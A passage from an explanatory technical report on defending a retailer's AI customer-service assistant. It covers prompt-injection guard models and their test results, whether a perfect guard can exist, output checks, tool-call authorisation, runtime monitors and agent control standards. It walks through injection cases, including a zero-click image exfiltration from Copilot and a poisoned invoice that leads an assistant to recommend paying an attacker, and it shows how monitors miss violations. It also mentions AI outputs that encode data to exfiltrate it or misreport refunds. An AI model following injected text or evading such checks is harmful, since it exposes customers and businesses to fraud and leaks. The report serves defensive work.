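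At these prices, cost is unlikely to be the deciding factor for the retailer, although its emails are longer than most test prompts and closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much on jailbreaks. Delay may matter more. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production team that wanted an answer within 100 milliseconds. Models called over a network could not consistently respond that fast. Smaller models on the team's own servers blocked too much legitimate traffic, and the model with the best balance took 150 milliseconds. The model runs three times on the kettle request, with new text to check before each run, so a guard that takes 0.7 seconds adds about two seconds. Customers would not notice this delay in an email reply but might in a live chat.

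A common compromise is to run a small classifier on every input and call a larger model only when the score is uncertain. The saving depends on how often the larger model is called. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that the designers of one such system say over 90% of traffic skips the larger model, without giving a measured rate. In the paper's tests of a similar design, at most about two thirds of traffic skipped it. For the retailer, this could mean at least 33,000 calls a day to the larger model instead of 10,000.

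Staff can also review the cases the guard is unsure about, provided that its uncertainty predicts its errors. Hu sent reviewers the half of the items that each model was least certain about and measured the error rate on the rest. For one model it fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but for another it was still 24.7%. Half of the retailer's traffic would be 50,000 emails a day, so its staff could review only a much smaller share.

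### Why test scores do not carry over

Liu's results for PIGuard are very different from those in the table above, where it looks like the best choice, with 92.1% detection, almost no false alarms and a cost of under $2 a day. Liu used two simulated environments for agents. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu ran each task's correct tool calls first with no attack present, so the results were certain to be harmless, and then with attacks planted in the data. In τ-bench, the attacks were in product names, which an outside seller might write. A third test set, BIPIA, has attacks inside emails, tables and answers about code.

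The false positive rates below are at each guard's default threshold. The detection rates are at a threshold that allows 1% false positives.

| Guard | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
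| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." an attack score of 1.00. Stopping every task in which PIGuard flagged a result would have halted 60% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attacker present.

Liu argues that a guard detects attacks in text whose form resembles its training examples. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, the test set where it does best. It also includes many of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that were not, so training on the sentences did not help it detect them inside a product record. Horizon-Labs instead trained its guard on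 documents and tool results with planted instructions. Liu searched the five training sources most likely to overlap with the tests and found no copied attacks.

Guards with many false positives on AgentDojo tended to have many on τ-bench too, but their ranking by detection rate changed substantially between the two benchmarks. The retailer can easily measure false positives by running its own harmless emails and order records through a guard. Measuring detection is harder because the retailer has to obtain or invent attacks to test with.

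Labelling the source of a text can reduce a guard model's false positives. One guard, Sheltron, accepts such a label with its input. When Liu labelled harmless τ-bench results as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. A deployer that already records the source of each text can supply this label without extra work.

These detection rates are upper bounds, because they come from fixed, published attacks and a real attacker can adapt to the guard. Waibl and colleagues found that 17 of 19 systems detected one technique less than half the time, even without such adaptation.

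Retrieved documents can also change a guard model's verdict on the same question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages reversed an average of 10.9% of verdicts, ranging from 3% to 24% by model, and 72% of the reversals turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one. When the same models judged answers as well as questions, 8.4% of verdicts changed.

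A single passage was enough to cause most of this effect. The guards reversed their verdicts on harmless questions at a similar rate, but most of those reversals corrected a wrong verdict. Encyclopedia text seems to push the guards towards "safe", which reduces false alarms but also makes them miss attacks. Of the two remedies tested, letting one model reason for longer reduced reversals by about half a percentage point. The other, telling the guards to ignore the documents, led three of the five to reverse fewer verdicts on questions, but for four of the five a larger share of the remaining reversals were errors.

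She et al. tested harmful questions rather than injections, but their result is a good reason to score the customer's message before the software adds any help pages. The help pages still need their own check, and because false alarms accumulate across checks, each one needs a stricter threshold than a single check would.

### Whether a perfect guard is possible

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that better engineering could not produce a guard that makes no mistakes. NIST, where Vassilev is a senior scientist, announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every hostile prompt.

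The argument adapts the version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n," where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a number. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. If there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true for some of them.

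A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, then stop and output x as soon as a checker accepts a proof that x can only be output by a program longer than n bits. The only part of this search program that grows with n is the number n itself. If n is a million, writing it down takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 10,000. If the search stopped, a program of about 10,020 bits would have output a prompt that was proved to need more than a million, which is a contradiction. So once n is large enough, a checker that accepts only true statements can never confirm that any forbidden prompt needs more than n bits.

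So no checker can prove some truths about forbidden prompts, but these concern the length of the shortest program that produces a prompt, which is unrelated to whether the prompt is harmful. A guard only has to decide whether x is forbidden, which the proof takes as given.

Suppose the retailer forbids every message that contains the word "refund". There are infinitely many such messages, so the proof applies to them, yet a one-line rule blocks them all. Vassilev and NIST conclude from the theorem that some prompt will evade every guard, but this example shows that the theorem does not establish that. The conclusion may well be right for prompt injection, and the test results above suggest that it is, but it needs support other than the theorem.

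Vassilev also extends the theorem to real models, which accept only a limited amount of text. The number of forbidden prompts is therefore finite, and programs no longer than n may be able to produce all of them. If they can, the statement is false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because a checker will not prove a false statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot prove.

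*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a policy as a set of forbidden texts and calls a guard exact if it blocks all of them and passes everything else. If the model can produce every finite text, as the paper assumes, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly classifies any given text as forbidden or allowed.

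If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, someone with an exact guard can determine whether a given text is forbidden by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it, which the assumption guarantees they will find, and then checking the guard's verdict. If the policy is undecidable, every guard must be wrong about infinitely many texts, because a finite number of errors could be corrected by adding them to the guard as exceptions. The paper is about outputs, but the argument is simpler for inputs because the guard receives the text directly and a customer can type anything.

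An algorithm can always check a text against a list of banned phrases, but a policy that forbids programs according to what they do when run is generally undecidable, a result that goes back to Alan Turing and Henry Rice. It is less clear whether detecting prompt injection is decidable. Amer and colleagues describe an undecidable case in which a reader carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, but they warn that an agent that can be fooled by a document is not such a reader. Decidability also applies only to a policy that defines a definite set of texts, and "against the deployer's intent" does not define one.

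Amer and colleagues treat length-limited text very differently from Vassilev. If text cannot exceed a certain length, the set of forbidden texts is finite. A complete list of them would be an exact guard, so the impossibility result no longer applies. The retailer limits the size of emails, so an exact guard for its inputs exists in principle. Listing every forbidden email is impractical, however, because with 100 possible characters there are 10^2000 different emails of 1,000 characters. If the policy is undecidable, there is also no general method for producing the exact guard for any given length limit. Amer and colleagues cite separate work which shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that a fast filter may not exist even where an exact one does.

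The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error, because infinitely many mistakes can all fall on texts that almost never occur. For any pattern of traffic, a guard could in theory use a list of texts that covers 99.9% of it, pass the permitted ones and block everything else. This guard would never let a forbidden text through, and it would wrongly block fewer than one request in 1,000. Nobody could compile the list, because customers' emails are nearly all different. But since such a list exists in theory, the retailer cannot work out its error rate from the proof and can only find it by measurement.

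Average error is also the wrong measure when an attacker chooses the inputs. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use, α × σ × λ, where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attack gets past the guard, and λ is the minimum loss from a successful attack. For the retailer, if one request in 1,000 is an attack, 10% of attacks get through and each success loses $100, the bound is one cent per request, or $1,000 a day. If attackers learn to get through half the time, it rises to $5,000 a day, even though the guard's false positive rate and its performance on ordinary email have not changed.

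### Testing and updating the guard

NIST's recommended response is sound whether or not the theorem supports it. Red teams, testers who attack the system with permission, constantly search for prompts that get through. Developers update the guard to block what the red teams find, and the organisation prepares to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev describes the economic goal as making new attacks cost more to find than attackers can afford. The retailer's refund limit helps because an attacker who spends $1,000 on an attack that pays $100 once loses money. The limit helps less if the same email works from many accounts.

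Suppose the retailer's red team finds an email that scores 0.2 but still makes the assistant request a refund it should not. If the guard uses a written policy, staff can add a sentence to cover the case. If it is a trained classifier, they collect similar examples, label them and retrain it. They should hold back some of the new attacks for testing, because the retrained classifier may detect the examples it was trained on but miss similar ones.

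Shire and Kim retrained their classifier with 419 extra harmless examples to reduce false positives. On harmless prompts written in the same style as those examples, the false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1%. On harmless prompts from public collections, it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. Testing only on prompts like the added examples would have made the problem look solved. The retailer's retest therefore needs recent emails from real customers, as well as attacks left out of the update.

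The threshold also needs resetting. Shire and Kim trained the same classifier five times with different random starting points, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A retailer that replaced the model but kept the old threshold could block far more or far less email than before. It is safer to run the new version alongside the old one for a few days, recording its scores without acting on them, and to switch after staff have reviewed the cases the two versions classify differently.

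All of this takes time, and the email the red team found may already be circulating. While the update is under way, the retailer can lower the refund limit or require staff approval for every refund. Either change takes effect immediately and works even when the guard misses the attack.

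## Checking outputs and actions before they take effect

When a guard misses an attack, the retailer can still limit the damage by checking the model's output before a customer or another system relies on it. The usual rule is to treat that output as untrusted data, like text a stranger has typed into a web form. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* explains that anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so software that passes the output on unchecked gives that person indirect access to whatever receives it. The rule also covers ordinary mistakes, since refunding $340 instead of $34 costs the retailer the same whether an attacker or a misplaced digit caused it.

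Output checks are often easier to write than input checks. An input check has to predict whether a sentence will mislead the model, whereas an output check may only need to confirm that a link leads to the retailer's own site or that a refund is no larger than the order.

### Schemas and constrained decoding

A program that reads the model's output needs it in a predictable form. For the refund tool, the retailer could write a schema with three fields: a five-digit order number, an amount between $0.01 and $100, and a reason, which must be "damaged", "late", "wrong item" or "changed mind". Schema validation compares the finished output with these rules and rejects anything that breaks them.

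Constrained decoding applies the schema while the model is generating its output. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The model then cannot put a letter where the order number needs a digit.

The rescaling can make a doubtful answer look more certain than it is. Suppose each reason is a single token, and the model gives "damaged" a probability of 0.3, "late" 0.1, and words that the schema forbids, such as "unclear", the other 0.6. After rescaling, "damaged" has a probability of 0.75. The refund record will probably show a damaged item, although the model's most likely answer was that the customer hadn't given a clear reason. Adding "other" to the list of allowed reasons and sending those cases to staff avoids the problem.

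Deployers still need to validate the finished output because it can be cut off at the token limit, and because some versions of constrained decoding enforce field names and types but not numeric ranges. Neither constrained decoding nor schema validation can establish that the content is right, since a $100 refund for Helen's $34 kettle fits the schema.

### Escaping, links and images

A browser treats certain characters as instructions to format a page or run a script. Escaping replaces these characters with codes that only display them, so "<" becomes "&lt;". If the assistant's reply contains a script, the browser then shows the customer the script's text instead of running it.

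The right form of escaping depends on where the text is going. OWASP recommends HTML encoding for web pages and parameterised queries for databases. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list adds terminals and code editors because control sequences in a model's output can change what those programs display. This risk can apply even to a retailer that only sends emails, since its engineers may read the assistant's logs in a terminal.

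Parameterised queries help only when the model supplies a value, such as a surname, for a command that a developer wrote. In one of OWASP's scenarios, the model writes the entire SQL query and a user asks it to delete every table. Because the developer wrote no part of that query, the defence must be to use a database account that lacks permission to delete anything. The retailer avoids the problem by giving its assistant an order-lookup tool that accepts only an order number.

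Escaping everything would be too strict for a chat window, where bold text and lists are useful. Models usually write these in Markdown, a simple notation that the software converts to HTML. The converter can use a short allowlist of elements, such as paragraphs, bold text and lists, and escape everything else.

Links and images in a model's reply need separate rules because they can leak data. A link leaks data only when someone clicks it, but many programs load an image as soon as they display the reply, sending a request to whatever address the model wrote. If that address contains part of the conversation, the site's owner receives it. The 2026 OWASP list now includes this automatic loading as a way for data to leak.

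Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, had a flaw of this kind in 2025. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* recounts that a single crafted email could extract corporate data from it without a click. The attack sent the data out in the address of an image that loaded automatically, getting past Copilot's filter for injected instructions and its restrictions on outside links. The security company Aim Security discovered the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it and said that no customer had been affected.

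A simple check would have limited the damage by blocking any image whose address the model had written. The injection would still have worked, and Copilot might still have given a distorted answer, but the check would have closed this channel.

The retailer can apply the same rule to links by keeping a numbered list of its help pages. The model writes only a page's number, and ordinary code inserts the address, so the model cannot add data to it. An allowlist of domains is more flexible but weaker, because a permitted site may forward requests elsewhere. On its own website, the retailer can also set a content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load material from. That policy has no effect in a customer's email program, so the software has to remove remote images before sending an email.

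### Leaks and unacceptable content

Scanning a reply for personal data is easier than scanning an email, because the software knows who will receive the reply. Helen's phone number, for example, is acceptable in a message to Helen. The software can compare every phone number, email address and postal address in the reply with her account and the retailer's own published details, and treat any that match neither as a possible leak. Names are harder to check because detectors differ so much in how many they find. The scan should run after the software has replaced placeholders such as PERSON_1 with the original names, so that it covers the text the customer will read.

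Secrets also vary in how easily software can detect them. Many access keys have a fixed prefix and length, which a pattern can match, and the software can also compare the reply with a list of the retailer's live keys. A password that a person made up has no fixed format. Keeping credentials out of the context is safer than trying to catch them in the reply, and OWASP's 2026 list advises developers to assume that attackers can discover everything in the context.

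Such scans also miss altered data. In another of OWASP's scenarios, the model encodes sensitive text before sending it to an outside server. A scan for phone numbers would find nothing, but a rule against loading outside addresses would still block the transfer.

Keeping sensitive data from reaching the model is better still. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that sits between agents and their tools, includes scans of tool responses for credentials, personal data and addresses that could be used to send data out. If the order system returns a courier's private phone number by mistake, the gateway can remove it before the model can repeat it.

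Content classifiers check for material that is unacceptable no matter who receives it, such as an insult or advice to open a kettle that is still plugged in. They are the guard models from the previous section, applied to the reply. The classifier should also receive the customer's question, because "Yes, that's safe" could be harmless or dangerous depending on what the customer asked. It will not detect a wrong return period, because that requires comparing the reply with the policy.

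### Complete replies and streamed text

All these checks are simplest on a complete reply, but chat applications often stream text, displaying each word as the model produces it. Suppose a model produces a 200-token reply at 50 tokens a second, and the classifier takes 0.2 seconds per check. If the software waits for the whole reply, the customer sees nothing for 4.2 seconds. If it checks and releases the text in blocks of 50 tokens, the first words appear after 1.2 seconds.

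The faster display has drawbacks. The classifier runs four times instead of once, so its false positives accumulate, as they do when a guard scores a long email in windows. A block may also mean something different without the rest of the sentence. For example, "You can have a full refund" may continue "only if you return the kettle within 30 days". The classifier should therefore score all the text so far, not just the latest block, though the text that follows will still be missing.

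Patterns can also be split across two blocks. A 16-digit card number with three spaces has 19 characters, so the software must always hold back the last 18 characters, or it might release the start of a number before recognising it. For a link, it has to wait until the address is complete. Some patterns have no maximum length, and only a check on the finished text can cover them fully.

The software can delete a message that fails halfway through, but the customer may already have read it or taken a screenshot. A sensible compromise is to stream only plain text and activate links and images after the final check. Tool calls should always wait until they are complete, since an incomplete refund instruction is useless. This problem doesn't affect Helen's complaint, because an email is sent all at once.

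### What to do when a check fails

The software can block the output, redact part of it, have the model write it again, or hand the case to a person. Similarly, checks written in code with Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, can let an operation proceed, deny it, cancel it and give the model feedback for another attempt, pause for human approval, or alter the content before continuing.

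| Response | Suitable case for the retailer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The reply contains a live access key | The customer gets no answer |
| Redact | The reply includes a courier's phone number | The remaining text may be misleading |
| Regenerate | A tool call lacks the order number | An attack gets another attempt |
| Hand to a person | A customer threatens legal action | Staff time and delay |

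Regenerating an output is the easiest way to handle an accidental error, especially if the software gives the model the name of the missing field. It also reduces the delay caused by false positives, because rewriting a harmless reply takes a few seconds, while a staff member would need minutes to review it.

Retrying is a poor response to a suspected attack, because the hostile text is still in the context. Suppose an injected instruction makes every version of the reply leak data, and the check detects 90% of leaks. If the software stops after the first detection, the chance of a leak is 10%. If it allows two more attempts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, assuming the attempts are independent. The software should therefore retry after format errors but stop after detecting a leak, or at least remove the untrusted passage before trying again.

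Redacting an output that instructs other software can cause the model to misreport what the software did. If code reduces a $100 refund to $34 without reporting the change to the model, the model may tell the customer to expect $100. The code has to return the changed amount to the model, or refuse the call and give the reason.

### A $100 refund, check by check

The retailer needs stricter checks before a tool runs than before a reply is sent, because a bad tool call moves money immediately, while a bad reply may mislead one customer. Most of these checks can be ordinary code. The Model Context Protocol won't supply them. As Microsoft points out, it covers how an agent finds and calls tools but defines no layer that decides whether a particular call should run.

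Suppose Omar Reyes logs in, reports that a $100 food mixer arrived with a cracked bowl and asks for his money back. The model produces a refund call for order 51907, with the amount $100 and the reason "damaged". The retailer allows up to $100 per refund without staff approval and has a second limit of $150 per customer in any 30 days. Omar received a $60 refund for a different order last week.

| Check | What the code compares | Result |
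|---|---|---|
| Arguments | $100 against the price paid, less earlier refunds on this order | Pass |
| Authorisation | The order's owner against the logged-in customer | Pass |
| Spending limits | $100 against $100 per refund, then $160 against $150 per customer | Needs approval |
| Human approval | The staff decision for this order and amount | Approved |
| Order of events | The approval's time, expiry and use against the refund call | Pass, and the code pays |

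The argument check first compares the call with the schema, then looks up the facts. Omar paid $100 for this order and has received nothing back, so the retailer can owe him at most $100. The call has no field for a customer number or a bank account. The code takes the customer from the login and returns the money to the original card, so an injected instruction cannot redirect the payment.

An assistant may need more than the user's rights to carry out a request. Omar may request a refund for his own order, but he has no right to make the retailer's systems pay it. The assistant therefore needs both Omar's access to order 51907 and the retailer's authority to pay up to $100. Auth0, which sells identity software, argues that the model should not decide whether an action is authorised, and that every attempted action needs explicit authorisation. Once both permissions are in place, the software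 can issue a credential that works only for this order and expires within minutes, because a general key to the payment system would put every order at risk.

BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a draft from a banking-standards body, applies similar ideas to a $4,200 invoice. The sample code names the agent, an accountable owner and the one action the agent may take, and a gate rejects any request that fails its checks. The agent's stated reason for paying includes the words "within delegated limit", but a gate should ignore that claim and compare the $4,200 with the limit itself.

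Omar's request is exactly at the limit for one refund but takes the 30-day total to $160. Limits on totals matter because an attacker who knows the $100 limit will stay below it. The retailer can also cap total daily refunds across all customers, though this stops only large attacks. If it normally refunds $60,000 a day and sets the cap at $75,000, the $10,000 a day of fraudulent refunds described earlier would stay under the cap. Once refunds reach the cap, the software should send further requests to staff instead of refusing them, or an attacker could stop refunds for everyone.

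Human approval works only if the approver has reliable information. Auth0 cites an OWASP scenario in which a finance assistant reads a poisoned invoice and recommends an urgent payment to the attacker's account. The manager trusts the assistant's explanation and approves the payment. Auth0 proposes sending the approval request over a separate channel, which makes it hard for the assistant to fake an approval but does not help a manager whose only information about the payment comes from the assistant.

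The retailer's approval screen should therefore display the price, the earlier refunds and Omar's photo directly from the company's systems, and label the model's explanation as the model's. The screen also needs the same escaping as a customer's chat window. A code sample in Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* cleans a tool's arguments before displaying them, since hostile text in an argument could otherwise change what the approver sees.

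Approval takes staff time, so the retailer has to choose when to require it. If it pays out $60,000 a day in refunds averaging $30, approving all 2,000 would take 100 hours a day at three minutes each. If the 30-day limit sends 5% of them to staff, approval takes five hours a day. Approvers with fewer cases are also less likely to click through them without reading.

The last check is that approval comes before payment. The refund code looks for an unexpired approval of exactly $100 for order 51907 and marks it as used when it pays. If the model repeats the call after a network failure, the code finds that the retailer has already paid. A claim in the conversation that a manager has approved the refund has no effect, because only the approval system can create the approval record.

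### Runtime checks on the history of a session

Checking a single message is not enough to apply that last rule, because the refund call looks the same with or without an approval. The software has to keep a history of events and check each new event against it. Computer scientists call this runtime verification and have used it on conventional software for decades. Two studies from 2026 apply it to AI agents, but their tests are small and artificial, so they are useful mainly for their designs.

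Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a monitor called C-Trace for four principles of the EU's data protection law. It records each message, tool call, tool result, consent and deletion request as an event, and labels the event with the types of personal data it contains and the purpose it serves. It then applies four rules:

- Unless a purpose is exempt, the agent may process data for it only after consent to that purpose.
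- Every purpose must be on a list that the deployer declared in advance.
- A tool call may contain only data that its purpose needs.
- After a person's data has been erased, no later event may disclose that person's identity.

The consent rule has the same form as "approval before refund". If event i uses data for marketing, an earlier event j (j < i) must record consent to marketing. Only the application's opt-in mechanism can create that record, so a customer's message saying "I already consented yesterday" does not create one. When a rule is violated, the monitor blocks the call or removes the offending data and checks again.

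The researchers tested C-Trace on four simulated applications: a shop, an airline, a medical-records assistant and a bank's customer-onboarding agent. They ran 400 attack dialogues and 100 harmless ones on each. All four agents used GPT-4o-mini, which was instructed to carry out requests without refusing so that its refusals would not be credited to the monitor. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in the shop, averaged over two equal sets of attack prompts. The last column counts only the dialogues in which the unmonitored agent broke the rule.

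| Attack on the shop | No monitor | Presidio | C-Trace, correct labels | C-Trace, 10% of labels missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing without consent | 100% | 98% | 0% | 5% |
| Use for an undeclared purpose | 59% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Collecting unnecessary data | 90% | 15% | 0% | 3% |
| Disclosure after erasure | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2% |

Presidio, the personal-data detector described in the section on input rules, stopped most attempts to collect unnecessary data. It caught almost no violations of consent or erasure rules, because a marketing email contains the same address whether or not the customer has agreed to receive it. This is good evidence that some rules can't be checked without a record of earlier events, and it doesn't depend much on the size of the test.

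The column of zeros is much weaker evidence. If the labels are correct, any violation appears in the monitor's history and the rules catch it by design, as Kahani and colleagues acknowledge. The zeros show that the code applies the rules properly. How well C-Trace would work for a real retailer depends on the labels, which the study produced using simple patterns. When half the labels were missing, 38% of the consent attacks on the shop succeeded.

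The researchers call a 10% loss realistic, and it may be for the data in their shop, which is mostly email addresses and order numbers. But even the best detector that Vats and colleagues tested missed more than 20% of high-sensitivity items, so a monitor for health data could do far worse than the last column suggests. Wrong extra labels cause the opposite problem. At a 10% rate, they made C-Trace block 8 of the shop's 50 ordinary dialogues, or 16%. The same share of the retailer's requests would be 16,000 a day.

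The study also shows that turning a legal principle into a rule involves judgement. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the agents, judged a sample of violations from the text of the law alone. It agreed with the test's verdicts in 88% of cases overall but in only 71% of those about consent. The retailer's lawyers would have to choose an interpretation before its engineers could write the rule. To help auditors, the researchers wrote the same policy in three languages and compared the results. The main program matched the second version on all 400 test histories and the third on all 720. One of these two, written in the policy language Rego, lets an outside auditor rerun the rules on stored histories with standard software.

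*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) examines how several monitors can control one agent. Its example is an agent that repairs computer systems and reports on its work. One monitor allows a repair only if an approval was given within the last six steps and a backup was saved within the last three. A second monitor never receives that history. It checks only the destination and text of each report, and rejects reports that go to an unapproved site or contain a secret.

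In the main test, which used no language model, a script issued 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. With no monitor, all six went ahead. Each monitor alone let a different two through, and together they stopped all six without blocking any of the 28 safe requests. Ferrando then ran the agent with a small language model, once in each of four scenarios, and presents these runs as illustrations. The main test shows that one monitor can catch what another misses, but six unsafe requests written by Ferrando cannot establish a detection rate for real traffic.

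A second test, with eight report requests, shows that the monitor's decisions depend heavily on the information it receives. When the software removed the labels that said which incident an event belonged to, an approval for one incident allowed a report about another. When it hid approvals from the monitor, the monitor blocked both legitimate reports. Ferrando proves that if two histories look identical to a monitor but require different decisions, as happened when the labels were missing, the monitor cannot be right about both. The retailer's approval events therefore have to include the order number, or Omar's approval could release someone else's refund.

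Filtering the events sent to a monitor can change the effect of a rule. The six-step limit counts only the events that reach the monitor, so if an engineer removes routine lookups to save space, an old approval appears more recent than it is. A limit in minutes would avoid this if the timestamps are reliable.

Ferrando also distinguishes what was attempted from what actually happened. Without this distinction, a gate could enforce the rule "no one has ever attempted an unapproved refund". One blocked attempt would then break the rule permanently, and the gate would refuse every later refund, including valid ones. The gate should instead check whether the current refund is acceptable given what has actually happened, while a separate log keeps the failed attempt for auditors. Clearing the monitor's memory after each refusal would be a mistake, since it could also erase a genuine approval or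 its withdrawal.

Ferrando also proves that such a gate prevents every unsafe action if every action passes through it, it rejects every unsafe request, a monitor failure blocks the action, and the gate handles requests one at a time. The last condition is easy to overlook. If Omar sends two messages within a second, two runs of the model may each produce a $100 refund. Both pass the check because the retailer has paid nothing yet, and both refunds go out. The refund code can prevent this by locking the order while it checks and pays.

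These checks are fast enough to be practical. C-Trace's rules took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event to evaluate. In Ferrando's tests, a guarded tool call took about 0.3 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.2 milliseconds with eight, though the monitors were dummies that responded immediately. A call to a guard model takes over a hundred times as long.

### The Agent Control Standard

Both monitors must be able to stop an action before it happens. A hook is a point where a platform pauses and lets outside code determine what happens next. Each platform currently has its own hooks, so a retailer that changes platforms may have to rebuild its checks.

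The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant to fix this. It defines how agent platforms expose hooks and how safety policies can act through them, so a deployer can write a policy once and use it on different platforms. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation, and says the standard extends its guidance on agents to enforcement while the agents run.

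The Agent Control Standard came from industry. At its launch in May 2026, the initiative named Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, as one of its creators. The specification is free to use under an open-source licence and has three parts. Instrument covers the hooks, which fire when an agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory or starts another agent, among other events. At each hook, a policy can allow, deny or modify the action. Trace covers records of what the agent did, and Inspect covers an inventory of its models and tools. Pillar Security, a founding contributor, argues that without a shared standard each security vendor builds its own runtime controls, which cannot carry over when an agent moves from one system to another.

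OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, a draft marked as work in progress, has almost the same three parts. Its examples show how hooks work in practice. In one example, an agent tries to generate 1,000 images, and a policy with a $50 limit refuses the call. In another, an agent requests every field for every customer in a database, and the policy changes the query to return only names and ID numbers for 100 customers. Changing the query limits a leak, but an agent that doesn't know about the change could report that the company has exactly 100 customers.

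The draft lists five hooks, including one before a tool runs but none for the tool's result. A retailer relying on these hooks would need to check tool results in its own code. The draft also allows a policy to block a document search but not to modify it.

The Agent Control Standard is still new. Before the donation, its code repository described version 0.1 as a public preview. The plan was to provide a sample implementation in version 1 and to add deny and modify operations to the Model Context Protocol only in version 3. That plan may have changed, but the retailer shouldn't assume that a product that supports the standard can block a refund. The retailer should test this by sending a call that the policy forbids and confirming that no money moves.

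The abbreviation ACS can also cause confusion because Microsoft uses it for its separate Agent Control Specification, which has a similar aim. Microsoft argues that existing policy engines can check permissions but don't determine when in an agent's work to check them. In Microsoft's software, the specification's code evaluates the policy, and a separate host layer calls that code and enforces the verdict. A contract or control record that requires only "ACS" could mean either one, so it should give the full name and version. It should also state what happens to a refund when the policy check itself fails.

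## Checking whether answers are supported by evidence

After her kettle refund, Helen asks how long she has to send back a toaster that works but doesn't suit her kitchen. The assistant replies, "You have 60 days from delivery to return the toaster for a refund. We'll refund your card within five working days of receiving it." The returns page allows only 30 days. The reply has the right format and leaks nothing, so the checks described so far let it through. If Helen posts the toaster on day 45, the retailer must either refuse a refund that its assistant promised or break its own policy.

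To catch this error, the software must compare the reply with the returns page. Researchers call an answer grounded when an accepted source supports it, but they differ on which sources count. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) accepts only the retrieved documents, so that anyone can verify a claim by reading them. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, also accepts knowledge the model absorbed in training. The retailer needs the stricter definition, because the 60-day figure may well have come from other shops' policies in the training data.

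### From a reply to separate claims

Helen's reply is partly right, so a single verdict on the whole reply would not be very useful. Checkers usually split a reply into claims, each a single factual statement, and look for the passage relevant to each claim.

| Claim | Returns page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A customer has 60 days from delivery to return a toaster for a refund | "within 30 days of delivery" | Contradicted |
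| The retailer refunds the customer's card | "to your original payment method" | Supported, if the order record shows a card |
| The retailer refunds within five working days of receiving the toaster | "within five working days of receiving the item" | Supported |

Each claim must make sense on its own. "You have 60 days" leaves out what the 60 days are for and when they start, so the splitter must add both. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected statements from 14 public benchmarks and used a language model to remove those that couldn't be checked as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." The model removed about 42% of the statements.

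An entailment model then estimates whether the passage supports the claim. Like a guard model, it may be a small trained classifier or a general-purpose model that answers yes or no. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) uses the same scoring formula as yes-or-no guards and treats a claim as unsupported if it scores below 0.5. The *Retromorphic Testing* design compares each claim with short passages first and then with the whole context, because an exception may be several paragraphs away from the rule.

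Numbers need an extra check, because a number can appear in the evidence and still be wrong in the reply. If the assistant told Helen she had five working days to return the toaster, it would be applying a real figure from the page to the wrong thing. *Finbot* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment-support assistant that links each amount or date to a particular field. For a $200 payment with a $50 refund, it rejects "Refund amount: $200", although $200 is in the record. The developers tested this approach on 60 errors of this kind that they had written themselves. Checking only that the value appeared in the right record caught 12, and checking the field as well caught all 60. Because the developers also wrote the rules, the perfect score mainly shows that the code works.

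A reply can mislead by omission even when every claim in it is supported. "You have 30 days" is true, but Helen also needs to know that the toaster must be unused. Nandi and colleagues made their software list the fields a question asks about and require the answer to cover them. An AI labeller rated 23 of 60 answers as supported and complete before this change and 50 after it. The answers that were still incomplete all passed the checks.

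### How accurate claim checkers are

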